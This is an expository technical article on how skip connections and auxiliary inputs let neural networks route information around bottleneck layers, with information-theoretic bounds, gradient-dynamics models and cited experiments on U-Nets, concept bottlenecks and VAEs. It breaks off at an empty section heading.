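# Skip connections and residual pathways that bypass bottlenecks in neural networks

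## What is a bottleneck, and when does another path defeat it?

In a neural network, a bottleneck is a layer meant to restrict what can pass from input to output. Designers use bottlenecks mainly to compress data and to give people a short or labelled list of values they can inspect to see what the output depends on. Many networks also contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and join it to a later activation. If a skip connection leads around the bottleneck, the network can learn to send information along it, and the bottleneck's values then account for only part of the output or none of it.

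### Layers, encoders and skip connections

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative values to zero, and passes on the results, called its activations. Training runs the network on examples, scores the output with a single number called the loss, and uses calculus to find the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats many thousands of times. The loss usually scores only the output, so training doesn't reward reaching the answer through one layer instead of another unless the designer adds a term for it.

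Networks with a bottleneck often consist of an encoder, which turns the input into a latent code (a vector or symbol), and a decoder, which turns the code into the output. In an autoencoder, the desired output is the input, so the code must hold enough information for the decoder to rebuild the input.

Skip connections come in two forms. Some append the earlier activations to the later ones. Others add them, as in the residual network, for which *Connections between Numerical Algorithms for PDEs and Neural Networks* (2021) gives the basic block:

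u = σ₂(f + W₂σ₁(W₁f + b₁) + b₂)

Here f is the signal entering the block, W₁ and W₂ are weights, b₁ and b₂ are offsets, and σ₁ and σ₂ are nonlinear functions. If W₂ and b₂ are zero, the block still outputs σ₂(f). The sum still includes f, however severely the inner layers restrict the signal. Engineers adopted skip connections because they make deep networks easier to train, which is also relevant to why training favours them.

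The transformer, the architecture of current language models, has an additive skip, or residual connection, around every attention block and every feed-forward block (or MLP), as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) notes. Each layer adds its contribution to a running sum called the residual stream. The final state therefore equals the embedding of the input word plus all the layers' contributions, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states.

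### Four ways to restrict a layer

A narrow bottleneck has fewer numbers than the input. For example, an encoder might turn a 784-pixel image into 30 values. A discrete bottleneck allows only a finite set of codes, usually through vector quantization, which replaces an activation with the nearest entry, or a few entries, from a learned list called a codebook. A sparse layer may have many units, but only a few of the units or their weights are nonzero, so a reader has little to examine for any one input.

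A concept layer has units trained to match properties that people have labelled, such as "has whiskers". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses a medical example in which one network maps an X-ray to concepts such as bone spurs, and a second maps those concepts to the severity of arthritis. The image affects the prediction only through the concepts. A doctor who sees that the first network has missed a bone spur can set that value by hand and observe the new prediction, which is called a concept intervention.

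People usually use narrow and discrete layers to compress information, and sparse and concept layers to make a network interpretable. These motives overlap, since a person could also go through and annotate a codebook of a thousand entries. In all four designs, the benefit depends on information having no path around the layer.

### The cut criterion

We can draw a network as a graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity the network computes from it. A layer limits the information reaching the output only if every path from input to output crosses that layer. Graph theorists call such a set of nodes a cut. If the output is still reachable from the input after we delete the layer, the layer is not a cut, and the remaining route is a bypass.

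The words "input-dependent" matter because a path may carry constants, such as learned offsets, which convey nothing about the input. They also suggest a test, which is to hold the layer's activations fixed and vary the input. If the output still changes, some path bypasses the layer. An unchanged output doesn't rule out a bypass, because the architecture may contain one whose trained weights are near zero.

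Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, define an autoencoder as having a bottleneck when its code has fewer dimensions than the input and no intermediate layer's output can bypass the code. A designer can therefore remove the bottleneck by widening the code or, even if the code stays very narrow, by adding skip connections from encoder to decoder.

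In a transformer, a bottleneck has to restrict the residual stream at every position at the same depth. A ten-unit layer inside the feed-forward block of layer 6 restricts only what that block adds to the stream, because the stream itself bypasses the block. Restricting the whole stream after layer 6, but only at the position of the last word, also leaves a way around. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, attention heads also read the states at earlier positions, so later layers can retrieve from them information that the last position no longer holds. Even a restriction at every position fails if a later part of the network receives an auxiliary input, as when a text decoder receives the preceding words directly.

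### The inequality behind the criterion

Information theory makes the argument exact. The mutual information I(X;Y) between two quantities is the average number of bits that knowing one of them supplies about the other:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

It is zero when the two are independent. Now let X be the input, Z the bottleneck's value and Y the output, and suppose they form a Markov chain X → Z → Y, meaning that once Z is known, X has no further bearing on Y. The data processing inequality then states that

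I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

The proof takes two lines. The information that Z and Y jointly hold about X can be split in either order:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

Suppose a network encodes an input X as a code Z, and a decoder computes its output Y from Z alone. Then X → Z → Y is a Markov chain, and I(X;Y|Z), the information Y adds about X once Z is known, is zero. The chain rule therefore gives I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y). The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z). No decoder of any size can restore information about X that the code has dropped.

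A skip connection breaks the Markov premise. If S is the signal on the skip, the network computes Y from Z and S together, so X can influence Y even when Z is fixed. The theorem itself survives, but it now applies to the pair:

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z,S) = I(X;Z) + I(X;S|Z)

The added term is the information about the input that is in the skip but missing from the code. If S contains a full copy of X, the right-hand side equals all the information in the input, so the bound no longer limits anything.

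Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, estimated these quantities in a real network. A U-Net is a U-shaped image network. Its encoder shrinks the image in stages, its decoder enlarges it again, and skip connections link each encoder stage to the decoder stage of matching size. In a plain chain of layers, information about the input cannot increase with depth. In their 23-layer U-Net, trained to outline cell nuclei, it fell towards the bottom of the U and rose again early in training at the layers where skip connections came in. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the output masks into 64 clusters, which caps the estimated information about the output at log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so their figures are best read as comparisons between layers.

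When they removed the topmost skip, the network still reached the accuracy of the full U-Net in about the same time, between 2,000 and 3,000 passes through the data. Removing the top two slowed training to about 8,000 passes, and without the top three the network had not caught up after 10,000.

### Counting bits

Suppose a discrete bottleneck transmits one code from a codebook of 1,024. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the code carries at most 10 bits, and less if the encoder uses some codes more often than others. If no other path bypasses the bottleneck, a fixed, deterministic decoder can produce at most 1,024 different outputs.

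A residual stream of 768 numbers, each stored at 16 bits, has 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits of raw storage at a single word position, more than 1,200 times the code's 10-bit limit. If the stream bypasses the codebook, that limit doesn't restrict how much information reaches the output.

The 12,288 bits are only an upper limit, and the stream usually carries far less. Before any layer of a language model has acted, the stream at a known position encodes only which word-piece is there. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is at most log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, spread redundantly over 768 numbers. The stream holds more information at higher layers, but many of its values vary together, and later layers may not respond to all of the differences. Raw storage therefore shows that a bypass has room for information, but how much it carries, and how much of that the output uses, must be measured.

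The same arithmetic applies to concept layers. A standard benchmark of bird photographs has 112 yes-or-no concepts and 200 species. Identifying a species takes at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, while 112 binary units can carry up to 112 bits. The layer's size therefore doesn't prevent the network from using these units to encode the species instead of the concepts they are named for. Units that hold probabilities instead of binary values have far more capacity.

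### Leakage goes through the layer, a bypass goes around it

A bottleneck's values can therefore be misleading for two reasons. Information can bypass the layer through another path, or there can be leakage, where every path crosses the layer but its values contain information they are not supposed to contain.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, constructed an extreme case from images of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and every 5 and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Their concept layer had two units, "is 4" and "is 5". Since neither concept was ever present, a classifier given the true concept labels could only guess whether a digit was odd or even, with 50% accuracy. They trained the concept units first, froze them, and then trained a second network on the units' two probabilities, which predicted parity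 with 69% accuracy.

A unit's probability for "is 4" depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else. That distance differs systematically between, say, 1s and 8s, so the probability also encodes information about other digits. It had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation in the images, and that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. This happened without a skip connection, and joint training did not cause it, because the concept units were not trained on the parity task.

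Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each unit to contain all the information about its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. A unit could even encode the entire input and still meet the objective. They add a penalty that pushes each unit towards a value that can be predicted from the concept label alone.

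A cruder remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. Park (2026) tested this in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they carried no information about the image or its class, and retraining. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a model that passes on continuous concept scores still classified about 65% of images correctly, where chance is 1%. A model with rounded concepts fell to chance. Rounding is not guaranteed to work in general, though. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless, random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images.

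In a bypass, by contrast, the extra information travels by another route, and the layer's own values may carry none of it. Some authors use "leakage" for both. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines task leakage as a concept unit holding more information about the answer than the true concept does, but it also counts side channels, which are bypasses built on purpose beside a concept layer, as a route for leakage. Reserving "leakage" for the layer's own values is more practical because the two problems need different repairs. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 does not block a side channel, and removing every skip connection would have changed nothing in the digit experiment.

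### A U-Net with nothing in the middle

The clearest demonstration of a bypass comes from *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders* (Guo, 2026), which predicts, before any training, how wide an autoencoder's bottleneck must be. The method measures how much small patches of the training images vary along each direction, then counts how many directions an encoder must keep to hold the reconstruction error under a chosen bound. For 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and an error bound of 1%, it predicts a 4-by-4 grid with 38 numbers at each location, or 608 numbers in all. The error is normalized so that always answering with the average image gives an error of 100%.

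As a control, Guo built a U-Net with its usual skips and fixed the terminal activation, the one at the bottom of the U, at zero for every image, so no information about the input could pass through it. The networks still met the 1% bound on all eleven datasets, which included digits, clothing, natural photographs and medical scans. The median error on held-out images was 0.071% and the worst was 0.109%.

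Depending on the dataset, the skips carried between 30.5 and 80.7 times as many numbers as the predicted terminal tensor. For the handwritten digits, they carried 21,952 numbers, or 28 for every pixel of the original image. They cannot contain 28 times the information in the pixels, and Guo does not treat the count as an entropy or a bit rate. The argument depends instead on the reconstruction made with the middle zeroed.

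These networks could not use the middle, so the experiment shows that the skips suffice for reconstruction. It does not measure how much an ordinary U-Net, with a working middle, relies on each path. Reconstruction is also the easiest task for a skip connection, because the target is a copy of the skip's input.

Guo then disabled all the skip connections, so that every input-dependent path passed through the terminal tensor, and searched for the smallest width that met each error bound on test images.

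| Permitted error | Median of required width ÷ predicted width | Datasets where the predicted width sufficed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.00 | 7 of 11 |
| 2% | 0.97 | 11 of 11 |
| 5% | 0.69 | 10 of 11 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 11 of 11 |

At the 1% bound, the four failures were each one channel too narrow (a channel is one number per grid location). At looser bounds, the networks needed much less width than predicted, because the formula is exact only for linear encoders and decoders, and nonlinear ones compressed further when more error was allowed. The image statistics still came close to predicting the minimum width at the 1% bound. Reconstruction in this design failed below some minimum width unless the skips were open, in which case it succeeded even at a width of zero.

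The U-Net's skips are meant to carry detail past the middle. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, designed the network to label every pixel of a microscope image, which requires both context and exact position. The shrinking half gathers context but loses resolution, so the skips copy high-resolution features across to let the enlarging half place boundaries precisely. This becomes a problem when someone treats the terminal activation as a summary of the image or uses the architecture for compression. Rebuilding one of Guo's 784-pixel digits from storage would require keeping the 21,952 skip values.

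A network with an open path also does not necessarily copy its input. Yong and Brintrup tested this with anomaly detection, where an autoencoder trains on ordinary data and should then reconstruct unfamiliar data badly. If skips led it to copy everything, it would reconstruct familiar and unfamiliar images equally well, and the method would fail. They trained on CIFAR photographs, with pictures of house numbers as the anomalies. The score was the probability that a random anomaly gets a larger error than a random ordinary image. The best bottlenecked model scored 0.696, and a model with an equally restricted kind of code plus skip connections scored 0.849. The order reversed when clothing images were the ordinary data and handwritten digits the anomalies. The best bottlenecked model then scored 0.992, and no model with skips scored above 0.928. Yong and Brintrup conclude that the networks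 had not learned the identity function. That is compatible with Guo's result, because a network can rebuild the kind of image it trained on entirely through its skips and still do worse on other kinds.

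## Why does gradient descent favour the path around?

A network with a bypass can often reach the same loss by sending information around the bottleneck, through it, or partly along each path. The bypass can also go unused, because later weights can multiply its signal by zero. Huang (2026) points out in *Muon as a Residual Connection* that later layers can mix or ignore what a skip connection passes on.

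Training tends to make a network rely on the bypass for two reasons. Gradient descent usually strengthens a short path faster than a path with several layers, so the short path may remove most of the error before the longer one has changed much. And if the bottleneck discards information that the target depends on, the network can reach a lower loss by using the bypass.

### The gradient through a residual block

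A residual block computes y = x + f(x), where f stands for the inner layers. Let J be the Jacobian of f, the table of derivatives of each of its outputs with respect to each of its inputs. A small change dx in the input changes the output by (I + J)dx, where I is the identity matrix. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss L at the block's input:

∂L/∂x = (I + J)ᵀ ∂L/∂y = ∂L/∂y + Jᵀ ∂L/∂y

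The first term comes from the skip and doesn't depend on f. If J is close to zero, the layers before the block still receive almost the whole gradient ∂L/∂y. Without the skip, they would receive only the second term, which would be close to zero.

The difference grows quickly with depth. Suppose ten blocks in a row each have a single input and output and an inner derivative of 0.1. Without skips, the gradient is multiplied by 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. With skips, it is multiplied by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

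Suppose f contains a bottleneck. As long as J is small, the layers before the block change mainly to reduce the loss through the skip. A codebook makes this worse, because a small change in an activation usually leaves the selected entry unchanged. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and designers must substitute an artificial gradient (the straight-through estimator).

A small J can slow learning in the inner layers, though it doesn't stop it. If f multiplies its input by a weight a₁ and then by a weight a₂, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both are small, both change slowly. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) describes this dependence as cooperation between successive layers.

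### Two paths that can both do the task

A model with three weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is

a₁a₂x + sx

and its target is x, which has unit variance. The weights a₁ and a₂ form a two-layer path, and s is a direct path. Neither path loses any information, so either could do the whole task, with a₁a₂ = 1 and s = 0, or with a₁a₂ = 0 and s = 1. Any mixture that adds up to 1 also has zero loss.

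Write r = 1 − a₁a₂ − s for the part of the target that the model still misses. The loss is half the mean squared error, which is r²/2. Start the two layers at the same value, so that a₁ = a₂ = a throughout training, and start s at 0. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

ds/dt = r  and  da/dt = a·r

Dividing the second equation by the first removes both r and time, leaving da/ds = a. The solution is a = a₀·exp(s), where a₀ is the starting value of a. Training stops when r = 0, which means that

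s + a₀²·exp(2s) = 1

This equation has one solution for each starting value between 0 and 1:

| Starting weight a₀ | Final share of the direct path | Final share of the two-layer path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.43 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 58% |

With a₀ = 0.1, the direct path initially grows at rate r. The strength of the two-layer path is a², which grows at rate 2a²r, or 0.02r, fifty times slower. It speeds up as a increases, but both paths learn from the same error, and by then s has removed most of it. With a₀ = 0.5, the two-layer path begins with a quarter of the task already done and at first grows half as fast as the direct path, which is enough for it to end up ahead.

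Extra depth puts a path at a further disadvantage. For a path of D equal weights, the same steps give da/ds = a^(D − 1). A three-layer path with weights of about 0.215 has the same starting strength, 0.01, as the two-layer path in the second row. The three-layer path ends with only 2.0% of the task, compared with 6.5% for the two-layer path.

So in this model the split depends on the starting size and depth of the paths, not on which can do the task. Many real skips have an even greater advantage because they have no weight to train. If s is fixed at 1, the skip already reproduces the target before training. The two-layer path then only adds error, and gradient flow shrinks it towards zero.

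### When the code loses information

Most bottlenecks discard information, which makes the path through them worse than the path around. Let x have a standard normal distribution and c be a one-bit code that is +1 when x is positive and −1 when it is negative. A linear model predicts the target x as αx + βc.

The best prediction from the code c alone explains 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance. But when the model also receives x, only the weights α = 1 and β = 0 give zero error, because c is not a multiple of x. If the target is wx plus independent noise, the best weights are α = w and still β = 0, because the code contains no information about the target that x lacks.

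Under gradient descent, β starts at zero, rises to about 0.34 because the code correlates with the target, and then falls back to zero as α comes to fit the target instead. Stopping training early can therefore leave some weight on a code that the fully trained model would not use.

The code keeps its weight if it supplies something the bypass cannot. If the target is x + c/2, the best weight on the code is 1/2, because no multiple of x can produce the jump at zero. But a nonlinear decoder could compute that jump from x alone, which would make the code redundant again.

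Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections on the Generalization*, worked out a case in which a skip changes what the code contains instead of emptying it. They studied a linear denoising autoencoder, which receives clean data X plus noise A and must return X. Its bottleneck has k units, and its output is W₂W₁(X + A). Adding an identity skip changes the error to

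X − (W₂W₁ + I)(X + A) = −A − W₂W₁(X + A)

The skip passes on both the clean data and the noise, so the bottleneck must now produce the negative of the noise. Ham and colleagues proved that, at the best solution, the bottleneck path keeps the k strongest components of the clean training data if there is no skip, and of the noise if there is one. The proof covers networks with more input dimensions than training examples, as regularization approaches zero. The skip also made the test error less sensitive to the choice of training sample, especially when the number of dimensions only slightly exceeded the number of examples. A designer might well add a skip for that reason, but anyone who then read the bottleneck's code as a summary of the data would be misled.

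### Short paths in residual networks

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) is an influential early study of how gradients divide among paths. It treats a residual network as a collection of paths. At each block, a path goes through either the inner layers or the skip connection, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths.

This picture is exact for gradients, because the product (I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) expands into eight terms, one for each subset of the three blocks. It is only approximate for the output, because a nonlinear block applied to a sum of signals does not equal the sum of the block applied to each signal.

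Veit and colleagues tested whether a residual network depends on particular blocks. They trained a 110-layer network with 54 blocks on the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, then deleted the inner layers of one block at a time, leaving its skip in place. The error hardly changed, except for a modest rise at the few blocks that shrink the image. In VGG, an older design without skips, deleting any one of the 15 layers reduced accuracy to chance. Even with ten blocks deleted, the residual network's error stayed around 20%. Such a network could probably do without a bottleneck inside a single block just as easily.

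Their next experiment measured how the gradient a path carries depends on the number of blocks it crosses. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient through the inner layers of k randomly chosen blocks and through the skips in all the others. The gradient reaching the input fell roughly exponentially with k. More than 95% of all paths cross between 19 and 35 blocks, but almost all of the gradient came from paths that cross between 5 and 17, which make up only 0.45% of the total.

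A short calculation reproduces these figures. If each block's inner layers multiply the gradient by g, the paths through exactly k of the 54 blocks together contribute C(54,k)·gᵏ, where C(54,k) is the number of such paths. The distribution of these contributions over k is centred on 54g/(1 + g). With g = 0.27, the centre is 11.5, and most of the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks.

Finally, Veit and colleagues trained a new network that used only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, so that most of its paths were short. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

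The path measurements have two weaknesses. Veit and colleagues made them on a fully trained network, so they don't show where the gradient went early on, when training was dividing the task among the paths. They also added up the sizes of the gradients, which ignores that gradients from different paths can partly cancel.

Later work supported the main idea. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) built wide, shallow networks with several sets of inner layers side by side in each block. With 1.7 million parameters, a 14-layer version had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, while two 110-layer residual networks of the same size had 6.61% and 6.37%. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%, so depth still mattered. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) corrected the static picture by finding that the mix of effective paths changes during training, mostly through a scale factor in batch normalization,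 a step that rescales activations. On that account, a residual network is easy to train and still keeps the advantage of depth. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives the same basic explanation for why skips help, which is that the path with the fewest factors dominates where gradients are small.

E, Ma and colleagues (2019) proved in *Analysis of the Gradient Descent Algorithm for a Deep Neural Network Model* that when a network with skips is very large and suitably initialized, the function that gradient descent learns stays close to a random feature model throughout training. Such a model leaves its inner features at their random starting values and trains only the weights that combine them. Under these conditions, training makes little use of the deep layers' ability to learn.

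### Exact theories of competing paths

The three-weight model is a small deep linear network, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Researchers use these networks because their training equations can often be solved. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) solved them for a single chain of layers. It also found that, from certain starting weights, a very deep chain takes only a finite amount longer to train than a shallow one, so depth does not always make a path slow.

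Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, extended the analysis to parallel paths. When the signal is strong, the weights p and q of two paths with D and E layers obey approximately

dp/dq = p^(D−1) / q^(E−1)

Setting D = 2 and E = 1 gives back da/ds = a. When the paths are equally deep, the one that starts slightly stronger extends its lead, and this effect grows with depth. Shi and colleagues found that each feature of the data tends to end up in a single path. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the random initial differences disappear and the paths share every feature evenly.

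These results assume infinitely small steps, but real training uses finite ones. Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that finite steps can reverse the outcome. Their argument is based on sharpness, or how strongly the loss curves around a solution. Gradient descent with step size η can't settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, because it overshoots back and forth. For paths of three or more layers, putting the whole signal in one path gives a sharper solution than spreading it across several. With two 20-layer paths, an even split cuts the sharpness to about 54% of the single-path value.

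In their simulations with large steps, the shallower path took most of the signal at first, as the older theory predicts. The weights then began to oscillate, and part of the signal moved to the deeper path. This happened for every combination of depths they tried, from three to seven layers, although the shallower path kept the larger share. They saw a similar shift between equally deep paths in a small nonlinear network.

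However, their finding doesn't carry over to the most direct kind of bypass. In the three-weight model, the sharpness of a zero-loss solution is 1 + 2a², which is 1 when the direct path produces the whole output and 3 when the two-layer path does. Large steps therefore favour the direct path, as the head start does.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. Muon, a recent optimizer, adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it has equal strength in every direction it affects. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version without momentum. For a single weight, this version keeps only the sign of the gradient, so a and s grow at the same speed. If the three-weight model starts at a₀ = 0.1, the two-layer path then ends up with 44% of the task instead of 6.5%. Adam, the most common optimizer for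 deep networks, probably narrows the gap too, because it rescales each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size.

### When sharing speeds up the longer path

A path can also learn faster because more of the training data uses it. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies linear networks with gates that switch paths on and off for each example. In its main task, a network receives data from one of M sources and must send the result to one of M destinations. The network could learn a separate path for each of the M² combinations or send them all through one shared hidden layer. Both solutions can fit the training data perfectly.

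If P combinations share a hidden layer, its weights learn at a speed proportional to P/M², and the layers before and after it learn at a speed proportional to √P/M². With M = 10, sharing the hidden layer across all 100 combinations speeds it up by a factor of 100 and the other layers by a factor of 10. Saxe and colleagues call this a race between pathways, in which the pathway that shares the most structure comes to dominate.

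The shared solution also worked for combinations the network had never trained on. In experiments with altered digits and photographs, the network had to train on about 40% of the combinations for this to happen. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the theory to ReLU networks, whose units set negative values to zero. In the task it analyses, a shared path always learns faster than one that handles only some of the inputs or labels.

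A bottleneck can benefit from this if it serves many tasks and each path around it serves only one. The advantage disappears if a single skip carries all of the tasks, because that skip is shared just as much as the bottleneck.

The optimizer can change this result too. Dragutinović and colleagues repeated the task with seven sources and seven destinations, training on 14 of the 49 combinations. Ordinary gradient descent on small batches reached the shared solution. The network trained with the simplified Muon fit the training data equally well but memorized the 14 combinations and failed on the rest.

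### Networks with two inputs

A decoder that receives both a code and a skip signal is much like a network with two inputs, such as a camera image and a depth map. Such networks often end up relying on only some of their inputs, and *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) notes that researchers have seen this with many ways of combining inputs.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* that a network relies on whichever of two inputs it can learn from faster, then largely stops learning from the other. They gave each input its own branch, with links that passed information between the two. After training, they replaced the information on the links with its average and measured how much accuracy each branch lost. In a network that recognizes hand gestures, the colour-video branch lost 63% of its original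 accuracy without information from the depth video, while the depth branch lost 1% without information from the colour video.

Wu and colleagues also built a test in which the easy input was unreliable. Each example paired a grey image of a digit with a coloured one, and the colour matched the digit closely in training but only weakly in testing. A network trained on the grey images alone classified 99% of test digits correctly. With both inputs, accuracy fell to 45%. It rose to 91% when they detected the imbalance during training and gave extra updates to the neglected input. Adding a second input does not always reduce accuracy. For 3D objects seen from the front and the back, a network with both views scored 90.1%, slightly above the 89.3% of the best single view.

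When both inputs were copies of the same data, the imbalance averaged about zero over many training runs, so neither branch had a built-in advantage. With different inputs, the average shifted clearly toward one of them. This supports the proposed explanation, though the favoured input may also have been the more informative one.

*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) gives an exact theory in which a network first learns from the input that is faster to learn, even if the other input contributes more to the answer. If the slower input is fully redundant, the network never learns to use it. Joining the inputs in an early layer avoids the delay in learning from the slower one. A bottleneck's code is usually the slower input because the encoder has to learn to produce it, while a skip connection carries usable information from the first training step.

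However, the easy input does not always benefit. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), one of three encoders had access to nearly all of the data. It reached 74.4% accuracy when trained alone, but only 2.6% inside a network that trained all three together, where the two weaker encoders stayed below 7%. The paper attributes this to the combined network fitting its training data before any encoder had learned useful features.

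### What can favour the bottleneck

No theorem guarantees that gradient descent always favours a bypass, and some common training choices work against it. Weight decay, for example, adds a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the three-weight model, producing the target x takes a sum of 1² = 1 on the direct path and 1² + 1² = 2 on the two-layer path, so the penalty favours the direct path. If the target is 3x, however, the direct path alone takes a sum of 3² = 9, while the two-layer path alone needs two weights of √3 and takes a sum of only 6. The smallest possible sum is 5, with s = 1 and a² = 2, and the two-layer path then supplies two-thirds of the output. Weight decay can therefore move strong signals onto the longer path while leaving weak ones on the direct path.

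Other penalties can make the imbalance worse. Wu and colleagues penalized the absolute sizes of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. The stronger the penalty, the more their networks relied on a single input.

Larger starting weights can help a longer path, as the example with a₀ = 0.5 showed. But when Saxe and colleagues started their networks with large weights, the networks still fitted the training data but no longer learned the shared solution, and they failed on new combinations. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) analysed two competing paths with one hidden unit each, and found that the more unequal the starting weights within the faster path were, relative to those within the slower one, the more likely the network was to specialize.

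The task may require both paths, for example when the target is the exclusive-or of one bit in the code and one bit on the bypass. The amount of data can also change which features a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grows, once the gain in accuracy justifies the added complexity. Their experiments on partly synthetic data followed that pattern. With enough data, a bypass that offers only a crude shortcut may therefore lose its advantage, but this limit doesn't apply to a bypass that carries a full copy of the input.

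Early training also affects how much of a feature each path learns. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) simulated two parallel paths and impaired one early in training, which led the other to learn more of the feature. The effect grew as path depth increased from 2 to 13 layers. A bottleneck whose code is uninformative at the start of training is at a similar disadvantage, and it may not catch up even if the encoder could later have learned a good code.

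## When does a decoder ignore its latent code?

A decoder can bypass its latent code without a skip connection if it receives part of the data through an auxiliary input. Researchers have studied this most closely in the variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder that can also generate new data. The decoder in a text VAE is often autoregressive, which means it produces one word at a time and receives all the earlier words as input. An image decoder may do the same with pixels. During training, the earlier words come from the real sentence, so they give the decoder information about the input that hasn't passed through the code.

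Unlike the networks in the previous section, a VAE has a training objective that penalizes information in the code, which also favors an empty code.

### What the objective charges for a code

For each input x, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the code, then draws the code z at random from that distribution, q(z|x). The decoder assigns a probability p(x|z) to the data. There is also a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which is usually a standard normal. If the codes follow the prior overall, a user can generate new data by drawing a code from it and running the decoder. Training maximizes

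E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder gives the true data a high probability. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For a single normally distributed number, the divergence equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1), which is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. If that holds for every input, the code contains no information about the data.

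With logarithms to base 2, both terms are lengths in bits. Let R be the average of −log₂ p(x|z), the number of bits needed to describe the data once the code is known, and let K be the average KL term. Training minimizes R + K. Two inequalities limit what a code can achieve:

K ≥ I(X;Z)  and  R ≥ H(X) − I(X;Z)

Here I(X;Z) is the information the code carries about the data, and H(X) is the entropy of the data, the smallest average number of bits that can describe it. The first inequality holds because K equals I(X;Z) plus a second KL divergence, between the overall distribution of codes and the prior, which can't be negative. The second holds because the code can reduce uncertainty about the data by at most I(X;Z). Adding the two inequalities gives R + K ≥ H(X).

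If the decoder needs H(X) + G bits without a code, where G is the excess due to its own limitations, then adding a code can reduce the total by at most G. An autoregressive decoder can in principle represent any distribution, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of each word given the earlier ones. G is therefore close to zero for a good enough decoder, and adding a code can save almost no bits.

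Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, reached the same conclusion from a scheme for sending data as a two-part message. They also showed that using a code lengthens the message whenever the encoder's distribution differs from the one that would exactly match the decoder. Practical encoders always have some mismatch, so a sufficiently powerful decoder does best with K = 0. This outcome is called posterior collapse, because q(z|x), the approximate posterior, becomes equal to the prior. It can affect only some of the code's numbers, much as a stack of discrete codes can end up with unused levels.

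### An example with ten letters

Suppose each example is a string of ten letters, either all A or all B, with equal probability. Each string then contains one bit of information, and a code that identifies the letter adds one bit to the KL term.

| Earlier letters the decoder receives | Bits without the code | Bits with the code | Net saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Each one hidden with probability ½ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
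| All | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, a decoder that stores what it has received can predict a letter with certainty unless every earlier letter was hidden. On average, it needs 1 + ½ + ¼ + … bits, or about 2 bits in total.

The last row is a tie only if the decoder uses the code perfectly. If the decoder gives the letter indicated by the code a probability of 90%, the first letter takes −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, in addition to one bit for the KL term. The total is 1.15 bits, so the model would do better without the code. In the first row, the same imperfection would raise the total from 1 bit to about 2.5, which is still far below 10.

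### Hiding words from a text decoder

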